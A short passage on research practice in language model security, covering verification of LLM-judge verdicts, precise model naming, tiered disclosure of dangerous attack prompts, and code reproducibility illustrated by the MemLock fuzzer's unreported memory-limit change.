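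In *Breaking the Assumptions*, three people independently checked a subset of the judge's verdicts and settled their disagreements by majority vote. The exact model version matters for both the judge and the defended system, because a provider may change a model without changing its common name. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists ambiguous model names among nine recurring faults in research on language model security, and found at least one in each of the 72 papers it reviewed.

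Some attack prompts are too dangerous to publish, but a report can still list their outcomes by prompt number. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for such cases.

Publishing code does not guarantee that others can reproduce a result. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier review of AI-based security papers in which only 20% of the code repositories tested reproduced the published results. But code can reveal what a paper leaves out. Schloegel and colleagues re-examined MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. Its published code lowered the memory limit of one target program, which made crashes easier to trigger, but the paper did not mention this. When they restored the normal limit, MemLock no longer found the crashes the paper had reported for that program.
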